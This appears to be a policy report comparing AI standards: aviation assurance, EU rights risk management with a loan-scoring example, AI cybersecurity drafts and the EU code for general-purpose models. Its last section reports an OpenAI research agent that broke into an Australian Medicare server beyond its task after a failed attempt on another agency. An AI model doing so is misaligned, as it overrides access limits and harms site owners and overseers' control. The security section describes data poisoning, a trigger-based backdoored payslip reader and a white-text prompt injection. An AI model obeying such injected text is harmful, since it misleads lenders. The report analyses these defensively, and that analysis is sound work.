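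The engineers then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its outputs. An independent reviewer also checks the data and the training. During flight, the aircraft needs to detect when it has left the declared conditions. It can check distance and angle with other instruments, but it may need the camera, and possibly more AI, to check whether the whole runway is visible.

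By this point EASA has a trail of evidence from the hazard to the aircraft's computer. The manufacturer proposes many of the details, such as the size of the boxes and the number of images in each, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA does not specify tools or processes. But EASA can reject the proposals before the aircraft carries passengers. A credit-scoring provider, by contrast, assesses its own choices, and an authority might not review them until the system has scored thousands of people.

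#### Explanations for engineers and for crew

One of the two kinds of explainability in EASA's guidance is for engineers, certification staff and accident investigators, who need to understand how the model behaves and what happened when something went wrong. The explanation can be technical because they have time to study it. The system also has to record enough data for an investigation.

The other kind of explanation is for the people using the system, such as pilots. These explanations should be clear, relevant to the task and available in time to be useful, and the manufacturer should make sure they are valid. A pilot about to land may need only a warning that the detector can no longer detect the runway, and would be distracted by a map of the pixels that influenced the model.

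EASA's objectives start from a particular user, task and amount of time. This solves part of a problem with Articles 13 and 14, which leave the provider to decide how much a deployer needs to understand. The objectives do not settle how to test validity for a complicated model. For example, Ryan describes an experimental cockpit system that helps crews compare options during a flight. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the software makes its reasoning traceable to the crew, but an assessor would still have to check whether the displayed reasoning produced the advice.

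#### The joint industry standard

ED-324/ARP6983 would give manufacturers a more detailed way to develop such components. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, a US-based engineering association, set up a joint committee in 2019 to prepare it. Their August 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, reported about 1,800 comments on the first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. The target is now the end of December.

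The draft presented in 2025 covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and required training to finish before the model enters service. It excluded components above level C, so a manufacturer that wanted to use the standard for the runway detector would need other systems to catch the detector's worst errors. This limit is better evidence of what the committee trusts than a general demand for robustness would be, and it leads to the same kind of design as Bloomfield and Rushby's guards.

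The committee left security and human factors out of the first issue and is preparing separate reports on both, so the standard will cover much of the reliability problem but little of what pilots need to understand. SAE International and EUROCAE plan to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a second issue.

One criticism is that better evidence doesn't guarantee a complete specification. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that neither ED-324 nor EASA's proposal contains a test of whether the documents governing an AI system cover everything they should. It attributes the difficulty partly to the loss of deterministic behaviour, in which the same input always produces the same output. That seems slightly off, because a trained network that no longer learns can be deterministic. The larger difficulty is that engineers cannot trace a particular weight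 back to a particular requirement, the way they can trace a line of ordinary code.

### What could carry over

The sector standards specify more exactly than the horizontal ones how to get from a hazard to the safety evidence, and sometimes which designs to rule out. They set few performance limits for AI. Precise limits are possible when the task is narrow, the conditions are known and an outside approver can require them.

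*Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) describes how medical-device manufacturers validate automatic inspections of products such as pacemakers. For high-risk inspections, they typically aim to show with 95% confidence that the system catches at least 99% of defects, which requires testing it on 299 defective items without a miss. This is possible because people can usually agree on what counts as a defect. Real defects are rare, so manufacturers sometimes have to make artificial ones.

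Credit scoring is also a fairly narrow task, and a provider could declare operating conditions for its scoring system. These might limit it to certain loan products, borrowers with at least a year of credit history, and periods when unemployment is below 8%. The software would send all other cases to a loan officer. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants "What should the system not be used for?", and a lender could ask its supplier the same question.

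The fallback would work less well for the lender than it does in aviation. When the runway detector fails, the pilot can usually abandon the landing and try again. In a recession, the lender might need loan officers it no longer employs to review every application, and refusing everyone would harm the applicants. In functional safety, harm means injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. A wrongful refusal doesn't clearly fit that definition, so the lender would need a different list of harms before it could use the method.

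Hiring is harder still, because employers disagree about what makes a good employee and never see how rejected applicants would have performed. A developer could borrow the runway rule and test the system on employers that were not in the training data. That would show whether the system reproduces past hiring decisions equally well at new employers, but not whether those decisions were good. Hazard analysis may transfer more easily than performance targets. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that applied the hazard analysis method STPA to a prescription-monitoring system and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

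A general-purpose model has no single task for which its developer could declare conditions. Guards are also hard to build because they need a definition of failure. For these models, Bloomfield and Rushby put more weight on outputs that someone can check and on resilience, the ability to recover after a failure. They warn that resilience is not enough where a failure would be irreversible.

A company that builds a general-purpose model into a narrower product can still use some of the aviation approach. EASA's paper proposes that a tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but should need it if people rely on the output without that check. For example, if the loan agent copies figures from payslips and an officer compares every figure with the original, the lender needs less evidence about the model. If the officer checks only one file in 20, the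 lender relies on the model for the other 19 and should have evidence that the model can read payslips.

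## Assessing risks to fundamental rights

Europe's draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, borrows its method from product safety but widens the definition of harm to include interference with fundamental rights, such as the rights to privacy and non-discrimination. It counts a wrongly refused loan as harm, which functional safety engineers might not. CEN-CENELEC define interference as "impairment of the protection provided", which can happen without leaving anybody worse off. If a loan-scoring company read applicants' private messages without their consent, it would interfere with their privacy, and so cause harm, even if its system scored every applicant correctly and they all got loans.

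ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the drafters finished their text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public saw it. The public enquiry began on 7 May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's Greek member took comments until 30 June, and its German member took them from 11 September to 11 November. The draft's catalogue entry gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date, about eight months before the rules for credit scoring apply.

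### From intended purpose to remaining risk

The provider needs risk acceptability criteria, which are rules for deciding which remaining risks to tolerate. The draft requires objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its clauses on the criteria come before those on analysing the system, which makes it harder for the provider to adjust the criteria to suit its results. The same clauses also cover updating the criteria, so an assessor should ask for the earlier versions.

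The provider then describes the system's intended purpose and the misuse it can reasonably foresee. The loan system's purpose might be to help officers assess personal loans of up to €20,000. Foreseeable misuse might include a busy officer rejecting applicants based on the score alone, or a branch using the system for mortgages. The draft's definition covers intentional and unintentional misuse, so the provider has to consider these cases even if its manual forbids them.

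In a risk assessment, unreliable output is a hazard, or potential source of harm. For example, a credit-scoring model might give low scores to people who have borrowed mostly abroad because they lack a domestic credit record. A hazardous situation arises when one of these people applies to a lender that follows the score. If most of the people affected belong to one ethnic minority, the refusals may be discriminatory even though the model has no data on ethnicity.

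Model A refuses 4,000 of the 80,000 applicants who would repay. Suppose 10,000 of those 80,000 belong to this minority, and the model refuses 1,000 of them, or 10%. It then refuses 3,000 of the other 70,000, or 4.3%. The model's overall accuracy of 92% doesn't show this difference.

The next step is to estimate the risk, which the draft defines as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a probability is ambiguous until somebody defines the event, much as a 40% chance of rain can mean several things. The company could describe model A's wrongful refusals in at least four ways:

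- 4% of all applicants
- 5% of applicants who would repay
- 10% of applicants from the minority who would repay
- a near certainty that somebody from the minority will be wrongly refused this year

All four are correct, and a company that wanted the risk to look small would choose the first.

The draft does not require severity to be expressed as a number. When a loan is refused, one applicant may miss a holiday while another goes without the van they need for work. The draft defines vulnerable groups to include people whose livelihood depends on the system's decisions. The definition also covers temporary causes of vulnerability, such as losing a job, so many loan applicants could count as vulnerable.

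Tests provide the evidence for these estimates. A small test set might contain only 20 good applicants from the minority, and the model might refuse two of them. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 31.7%, so the test would not show whether the minority does worse than everyone else. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have set in advance, but a threshold for each group is of little use unless the test includes enough of its members. The company also has to find out who belongs to the minority, and EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin.

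The draft has a hierarchy of controls for risks that are too high. Article 9 gives an order of preference, which for the loan system could mean:

1. Change the design, for example by adding foreign credit records to the training data.
2. Protect people from the risks that the design cannot remove, for example by sending applications with a missing record to an officer without a score.
3. Inform and train the lender, for example by warning officers that scores are less dependable for people who have borrowed abroad.

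After applying the controls, the provider evaluates each remaining risk and then the overall remaining risk. If better data cut the minority's rate from 10% to 7% and changed nothing else, model A would wrongly refuse 3,700 people instead of 4,000. The overall judgement is harder because the provider also has to consider risks to privacy and the harm to people who get loans they cannot repay, and these harms cannot all be measured in the same unit.

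The work continues after launch, and the draft has clauses on collecting information from use, reviewing it and acting on it. It relies on a companion draft for logging, and the contents list in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* includes events that help people analyse risks to fundamental rights. Logs can show that the minority's refusal rate is rising but not how many of those refusals were wrong. Complaints and successful appeals can provide some of that missing information.

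### Explanations as a control

An explanation can reduce risk by helping someone notice or contest a mistake. Under the draft, the probability of harm depends partly on whether people can avoid or limit it, and people may be vulnerable because they lack a right to an explanation or a way to contest a decision.

A refusal letter is still a weak control by itself. If one in five of the 1,000 wrongly refused minority applicants contested the decision, and half of them succeeded, 100 would get their loans and the rate of wrongful refusal would fall from 10% to 9%. Even this depends on the letter giving the real reason. An applicant is unlikely to send in her foreign credit record if the letter mentions only her debts.

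The explanation may do more good if it reaches the developer, who can see that missing records lower the scores and correct the cause for everyone. The company should therefore use explanations partly to find design changes, and not as a substitute for making them.

Companies may be relying too much on human oversight. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed people who work with high-risk AI and found that many providers focus on human oversight to reduce risks, although overseers may trust a system too much or miss its mistakes.

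### Whether a 10% error rate is acceptable

The draft requires the company to compare model A's remaining risk with the company's own criteria, but not to conclude that 10% is too high or that the gap between the groups is too wide. The four criteria below are objective in the sense that anyone applying them to the same data would reach the same result. All rates are for applicants who would repay.

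| Possible criterion | Model A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses at most 5% of applicants | 5% | Pass |
| The model refuses at most 8% in either group | 10% in the minority | Fail |
| The minority's refusal rate is at most twice the others' | 2.3 times | Fail |
| The minority's approval rate is at least 80% of the others' | 94% | Pass |

The last two criteria both compare the groups, but the difference looks large when the company compares refusals and small when it compares approvals. "Objective" is therefore a weak restriction, and a limit of 50% for every group would also satisfy it.

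The draft defines acceptable risk as the level accepted "based on the current values of society", but the provider has to work out what those values are. The definitions describe consultation as useful for setting the criteria and mention campaign groups and independent experts as possible representatives of affected people. A provider that consulted the minority's representatives would probably hear objections to the first and last criteria in the table, but the definitions alone do not give those representatives a veto.

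EU law also limits the company's choice by banning ethnic discrimination in access to services, including loans. A practice that puts a minority at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. If using foreign credit records would reduce wrongful refusals at little cost, the lender would struggle to show that its existing model was necessary. If the Commission cites prEN 18228, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with the AI Act's risk management duty, but this presumption will not protect anyone from a discrimination claim.

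Annex C of the draft covers fundamental rights and has a section on setting acceptability criteria for interferences with them. The annex is informative, so a provider can comply with the standard without following it. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law sometimes allows others to limit. A third category, privately enforceable rights, covers those that companies as well as states have a legal duty to protect, for example under data protection and discrimination laws.

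The criteria should depend on these categories. A company could reasonably set a tolerable error rate for a qualified right, but setting a tolerable rate of interference with an absolute right would contradict the draft's own definition. Most disputes about lending concern qualified rights, so the categories don't determine whether 10% is acceptable.

### Whether rights fit on a risk scale

Some scholars object to treating fundamental rights as a matter of risk. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell describe the Act as protecting fundamental rights with the tools of product safety. Lawyers traditionally ask the yes-or-no question of whether somebody has violated a right, while risk managers ask how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. On the strictest view, measuring the value of a right is a contradiction, because a right is supposed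 to protect a person even when violating it would be convenient for others.

When risk is calculated as probability times severity, the ranking of risks depends partly on the severity scores, and neither the Act nor the case law provides the right ones. Suppose a company gives a confusing letter a severity of 1 and ethnic discrimination a severity of 50. A 50% chance of a confusing letter and a 1% chance of discrimination would both produce a risk of 0.5, so the company could treat them as equally urgent. If it had rated discrimination at 20, that risk would be 0.2 and the confusing letter would come first.

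Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, argue that assessors can and should measure the degree of interference with a right, rather than only answer yes or no. They place interferences on a spectrum from ordinary social contact to outright violation. They criticise existing methods for relying on vague words such as "gravity" and "intensity", and propose measures from objective, subjective, individual, collective and societal perspectives. For the loan system, these might include the number of people refused, how humiliating they found it, and whether the refusals deepened an existing inequality. They argue that without usable criteria, the assessments that EU digital laws demand are meaningless.

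Gasiola and colleagues also think that measurement and rights are compatible. In their reading, the Act first weighs a system's potential harm against its purpose, then the benefit of regulating it against the burden. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. They argue that the Act implies a severity-first method, which would make it harder for the company to offset the severity of discrimination with a low probability than if it multiplied the two. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) similarly proposes estimating likelihood and severity, then applying a balancing test.

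Another way to avoid false precision is to rate each right separately. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out such a method for researchers who apply for EU funding, though the document is advice, not official EU guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the assessor rates each right low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely and serious the harm is, how many people are at risk and how hard the harm would be to remedy. The method produces no total score, so the loan company could not use good privacy protection to cancel out discrimination. The assessor would still have to decide whether a 10% rate of wrongful refusal deserves a medium or high rating.

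The best argument for a structured process is that companies otherwise overlook many rights. In interviews reported in FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), providers generally knew about privacy and discrimination risks, but many did not consider other rights. For example, providers of systems that assess children's reading often failed to consider the right to education. A list of rights would help even if the ratings were crude.

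FRA reached an agreement with the European standards bodies in January 2026, the month after the drafters finished the version they sent to the Commission. The foreword to the May draft credits only JTC 21 with preparing it. FRA may have a better chance of influencing the revisions made after the public enquiry.

A process is less helpful when people disagree about the limit. Leaving the method to the company also lets providers and deployers choose measurements that make their systems look less risky, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". The four descriptions of model A's refusals show how easily a company could do this without reporting a false figure. d.pia.lab (2025), a Brussels research group on impact assessment, told the Commission that the meaning of a risk to fundamental rights was still unclear and asked for examples and a more detailed method.

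More detailed methods would not settle who should set the limit. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* that these judgements need public legitimacy, with guidance or involvement from regulators and real input from the people affected. This seems right for model A. The company can calculate how many wrongful refusals another month of development would prevent, but it has a financial interest in deciding that the remaining ones are acceptable.

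The emphasis on process begins with the Act. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, which four people with backgrounds in AI engineering and research classified. Most required a process or a document, and only a minority directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete data. Lawyers might have classified some requirements differently, but the result helps explain why a standard written to support the Act would specify how to choose a limit without supplying one.

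### Article 27 and the lender's own assessment

prEN 18228 is for providers, but some deployers also have to assess risks to rights. The EU AI Act's *Article 27* applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain financial systems, including credit scoring. The lender must therefore carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the loan system. It has to describe how it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if the risks materialise.

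This duty applies from 2 December 2027. The Commission published a draft template on 16 November 2026, with input from FRA, and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

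Article 27(2) of the EU AI Act lets a deployer in similar cases rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This would save work, but the earlier assessment could understate the error rate for the deployer's own applicants. In the provider's figures, the minority makes up 12.5% of good applicants, and the model wrongly refuses 5% of good applicants overall. At a branch where the minority makes up 40% of good applicants, the overall rate would be 6.6%, even if each group's error rate stayed the same. The lender should at least recalculate the overall rate using its own mix of applicants.

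Article 27 does not forbid the lender from using the system after a bad result, and the lender doesn't need the authority's approval. However, the authority can investigate, and under Article 82 it can demand corrective action if a system presents a risk to fundamental rights despite complying with the Act. How well this works will depend on whether the authority's staff read the templates. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, sets out a five-phase assessment and says the assessment must inform the decision to deploy rather than justify it afterwards.

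CEN and CENELEC have a separate project on assessing impacts on fundamental rights. It was still at the pre-draft stage in October 2024, according to AI Standards Hub's *Impact assessment in the context of the EU Fundamental Rights*.

### International and US assessments

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can follow it. It complements ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, which requires an impact assessment but leaves much of the method open. Because ISO/IEC 42005 contains only guidance, a company that finds a serious impact and does nothing does not violate it.

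HUDERIA is a method from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The organisation's AI committee adopted it in November 2024. The Council of Europe describes it as guidance for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An organisation using HUDERIA first analyses the AI system's context to decide how much further work the system needs. It then involves affected people, assesses the impacts, and writes a plan to reduce them and provide remedies. HUDERIA is not binding, although a government could require its own agencies to follow it.

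The United States has used binding instructions for federal agencies. In March 2024 the White House budget office defined two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, and required extra precautions for each. A new memo in April 2025 replaced them with a single category, "high-impact" AI, which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices, including testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. The new memo dropped some earlier requirements for rights-impacting systems, such as specific steps against algorithmic discrimination and, where practicable, a chance to opt out.

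| Instrument | Who must act | Trigger | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Providers that choose to follow it | Developing or changing an AI system | The provider adds controls until the risk meets its own criteria |
| Article 27 | Certain deployers | First use of a high-risk system | The deployer reports to the authority, which can investigate |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | The organisation decides | The organisation decides |
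| HUDERIA | Nobody, unless a government requires it | An initial analysis of the context | The organisation plans how to reduce the impact and provide remedies |
| US memo of April 2025 | Federal agencies | Use of high-impact AI | The agency must stop using a system that lacks the minimum practices, unless it grants a waiver |

The US memo has the clearest consequence, but that consequence follows from a missing precaution rather than a high error rate. The memo would not apply to a private lender, but a federal agency that used model A to award loans would have to stop if it had skipped the impact assessment. The memo sets no numerical limit to determine whether the agency could continue if it had completed every step and recorded that the model wrongly refused 10% of good applicants from a minority.

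## Security and public safety risks

The AI Act treats attacks on AI systems, such as altering a payslip so that a loan-scoring system misreads it, separately from harm that AI systems could cause or help someone cause, such as fraud using fake payslips written by a chatbot. Article 15(5) requires providers of high-risk systems to protect them from attack. Article 55 deals with large-scale harm from the most advanced general-purpose models. A company can solve either problem and still have the other, since a model that nobody can steal or trick might itself break into other people's computers.

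### Attacks on AI systems

CEN sent prEN 18282, the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, to public enquiry on 7 May 2026 and lists the standard's publication date as 12 January 2027. The draft covers five main kinds of problem.

| Problem | What happens | How it might affect the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker manipulates the data that trains the model | A gang takes out 50 small loans, names the same invented employer each time and repays them all. The retrained model trusts that employer, and the gang applies for 50 large loans. |
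| Model poisoning | An attacker manipulates the model itself or a ready-made part of it | The company downloads a program for reading payslips, which reads any payslip with a certain mark as showing €5,000 a month. |
| Model evasion | An attacker builds an input that makes the system go wrong | An applicant misspells an old address so that the software doesn't find her past defaults. |
| Confidentiality attack | An attacker extracts information about the training data or the model | A competitor sends in invented applications and works out the scoring formula. |
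| Model flaw | Someone exploits a weakness in the model's design or settings | The form accepts a debt of minus €20,000, which adds 60 points to the score. |

For each problem, the draft has clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The company could defend against the gang by checking employers against a business register and watching for clusters of loans to people with the same employer. If it found a cluster, it could stop retraining, delete the false records and train the model again. It could also limit the size of loans to people whose employer it has not seen before.

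Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the model instructions that conflict with its intended use. If the lender's agent reads payslips, an applicant could add a line of white text, invisible to the loan officer, with an instruction to recommend approval.

Exact scores, like refusal letters, can reveal the formula. A competitor who knew that the scorecard adds up three factors could work out the rest of the formula from the scores of four invented applications. One would have zero for every factor, and the other three would each change one factor. The company can limit how many applications a customer submits, or stop reporting exact scores, but the lender still has to explain its refusals.

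According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure works well enough. However, the contents list puts the acceptance criteria for tests on the same page as two kinds of testing and the start of the next clause, which leaves hardly any room for a limit for each attack. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use another one and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft also has no risk management system of its own. Its results feed into the provider's general risk process, in which the provider sets the acceptability criteria.

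### Where security overlaps with robustness

An applicant who misspells an address by accident and one who does it to hide a default may type the same thing. Article 15(4) covers errors and inconsistencies, and Article 15(5) covers attacks, so the same misspelling could come under either. The company needs to test robustness by measuring how often ordinary misspellings lead to a wrong score, and security by checking whether someone trying to get a wrong score can find a misspelling that produces one.

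A company could use one attack program to test both robustness and cybersecurity, since the draft ISO/IEC standard on statistical robustness testing already includes adversarial inputs. But the two European drafts may leave a gap. CEN describes resilience against "unauthorized third parties", which might not cover a loan applicant who manipulates the form, because she is entitled to fill it in. The sensible reading is that she is not authorised to manipulate it. If the drafters intend a narrower meaning, the robustness standard will have to cover applicants who cheat.

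### Why a reliability test doesn't measure an adversary

Suppose a loan-approval system has a fault that makes it approve one in 10,000 possible applications whatever the applicant's debts. The system would have a 74% chance of passing 2,995 random test applications without a failure, and honest applicants would rarely trigger the fault. But a fraudster who uses a program to submit 10,000 random applications has a 63% chance of finding it. He can then submit the same details under a new name every day, and the system will fail on nearly all of his applications.

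A poisoned model is even harder to catch by random testing. If it misbehaves only when the employer has one particular eight-letter name, a tester who tries 3,000 of the about 209 billion possible names at random has roughly a one in 70 million chance of finding the one that triggers the misbehavior.

The formula for the number of tests assumes that test conditions match those of use, but an attacker chooses the conditions, so running more random tests is a poor defence. The report of a security test should instead state the testers' resources, for example: "Five testers with an ordinary customer's access, 10,000 queries a day and two weeks could not get a loan approved for anyone with debts over €50,000." Other testers might still succeed, and someone may invent a new attack later, but a lender can compare these resources with those of the fraudsters it expects.

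### The EU Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the other problem, harm that a capable model could do or help with. The Code is voluntary, and the chapter is relevant only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's questions and answers. The chapter would not apply to the loan-scoring company but might apply to the developer of the language model inside a loan agent.

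A provider that signs the Code has to write a safety and security framework, which describes how it will keep "systemic risks" acceptable. These are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks of this kind before the Code existed. Before releasing a model, the provider goes through the following steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The provider draws up its own list and adds four risks that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then writes scenarios for each risk.
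2. **Analyse them.** It gathers information from outside, such as records of past incidents, evaluates the model, works out how harm could come about and estimates the risk. It also continues to monitor the model after release.
3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** It compares the results with criteria in its framework.
4. **Reduce them.** If a risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards or tighter security and starts again from the first step.
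5. **Report.** It sends its results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and also reports serious incidents.

#### Who sets the thresholds

Under the Code, each provider sets its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk. Its framework has to include "a description and justification of the systemic risk acceptance criteria", with a series of risk tiers and the safeguards it would need at each. Suppose two developers test how often their models can break into a practice network, and one sets its tier at a 50% success rate while the other sets it at 80%. A model that succeeds 60% of the time would trigger extra safeguards at the first company but not at the second, and both could be following the Code.

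The Code makes it harder for a provider to move a threshold unnoticed. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of the provider confirming it, and every update must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. The provider also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. If it raised that tier just before the estimated date, the AI Office would have good reason to ask why. This is stricter than the draft ISO/IEC standard on statistical robustness testing, which lets a company set its tolerance after seeing how well its model performs.

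CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power itself. That seems right, because an AI Office that only reads reports could spot a weak threshold but not a badly run test.

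#### What it requires of evaluations

Under the Code, providers run "lighter-touch" evaluations at intervals during development, and full evaluations that must follow Appendix 3. Full evaluations must be scientifically rigorous, which includes producing results that are valid within the test, informative about use outside it, and reproducible. Testers need suitable qualifications and enough time, computing power and access to the model, and they must try as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as a realistic malicious actor would. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator.

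METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, published an example framework with similar headings, including qualified teams, adequate resources and rigorous evaluations. Neither a heading nor a requirement for rigour specifies how many tests a provider should run, and the Code sets no minimum number or confidence level. Lighter-touch evaluations do not have to follow Appendix 3, so its rules on quality are weakest during development.

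Reliability and interpretability play only minor roles in the Code. It lists unreliable performance among the tendencies that can make a model risky, and a lack of explainability or transparency among the other sources of risk. It also gives methods for making a model's written reasoning more transparent as an example of an emerging safeguard. A provider could comply with the Code without being able to interpret its model's internal workings.

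Greater reliability can make a model more dangerous. A model that writes a working attack program in 2% of independent attempts has an 87% chance of producing at least one in 100 attempts, though most engineers would call it unreliable. Raising that rate to 50% would make the model more reliable and save an attacker time. Evaluators of dangerous abilities therefore need to report the chance of at least one success over many attempts, as well as the average success rate.

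#### Who is responsible inside the company

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) examines how to interpret the four responsibilities that providers must assign under Commitment 8 of the Code. Risk owners manage the risks of their own activities, such as training a model. Others support and monitor the risk owners. Assurance staff check independently whether the arrangements work, and a supervisory body, such as a board committee, oversees everyone. The report also covers providers' duties to give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy attitude to risk.

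The report focuses on assigning responsibilities, which it describes as the part of Commitment 8 most in need of clarification, and includes a detailed checklist. The AI Office can check fairly easily whether a company has named a risk owner, but it will find it harder to tell whether that person could stop a profitable training run.

### The US accord and federal standards work

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a similar division of labour. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The table compares the Code's four responsibilities with the accord's four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026) describes them in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

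| Task | Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Manage the risk | Risk ownership | Internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended |
| Check the day-to-day work | Risk support and monitoring | An internal team |
| Check independently | Risk assurance | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Oversee the rest | Risk oversight | An independent committee of the board |

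The match is only approximate. The larger difference is that the Code helps companies comply with a law, whereas the accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

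A company could meet the deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start a month before any minimum standards exist. Those standards are internal, so each company could write its own, and passing an audit would not show that the standards are high enough.

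The commitments in these accounts include neither reliability nor interpretability. An auditor who asks whether a control works is asking about the control's reliability, not the model's.

The 2023 AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, lists "valid and reliable" and "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST uses "reliable" as railway engineers do, for performance over a time interval under stated conditions. It uses "interpretability" for what an output means in light of the system's purpose. The framework is voluntary and does not specify how reliable or interpretable a system should be.

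NIST's work on advanced models focuses more on what they can do. In January 2025 it issued a second draft of guidance on managing the risk of people misusing powerful models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads government evaluations of models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models with the government so it could assess their capabilities and security, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

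An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. The administration had not published the framework by 9 September, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others wrote to the president asking him to release it. Until the administration releases the text, outsiders cannot check whether it requires reliability or interpretability, or how much of either.

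### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website with data on Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without an account or password.

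The Australian government said the agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it handled its response.

#### What might have prevented it

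An accuracy test probably wouldn't have caught the problem. If the testers had checked only whether the agent found the right figures on medical spending, breaking into a server with more figures might even have improved its result. The agent was clearly unreliable under the ISO/IEC definition, which is about consistent intended behaviour, but a tester could have shown this only if someone had listed "does not break into websites" as part of that behaviour. The accord, which came three months after the Medicare incident, now asks companies to ensure that their agents don't break into websites.

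prEN 18282 would not have helped either, because it protects AI systems from attackers and here the AI system was the attacker. Ordinary security on the government's server could have stopped it. That is the kind of security the draft leaves to other standards, and OpenAI could not rely on every website in the world having it.

Restricting the agent to approved websites would probably not have been enough, because a list for research on medical spending would probably have included the Medicare statistics site. OpenAI would have had to restrict what the agent could send to the site, or give the agent saved copies of public pages. Either measure would have controlled the agent's environment and worked without anyone understanding its reasoning.

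The best chance to prevent the breach may have come when the agent tried and failed to break into the Institute of Health and Welfare. Software that recognised the attempt and stopped the agent would have kept it away from Medicare. Interpretability might have helped if the agent's written reasoning or internal activity had revealed what it was trying to do. But written reasoning can leave out important information, and the agent's requests to the server were better evidence.

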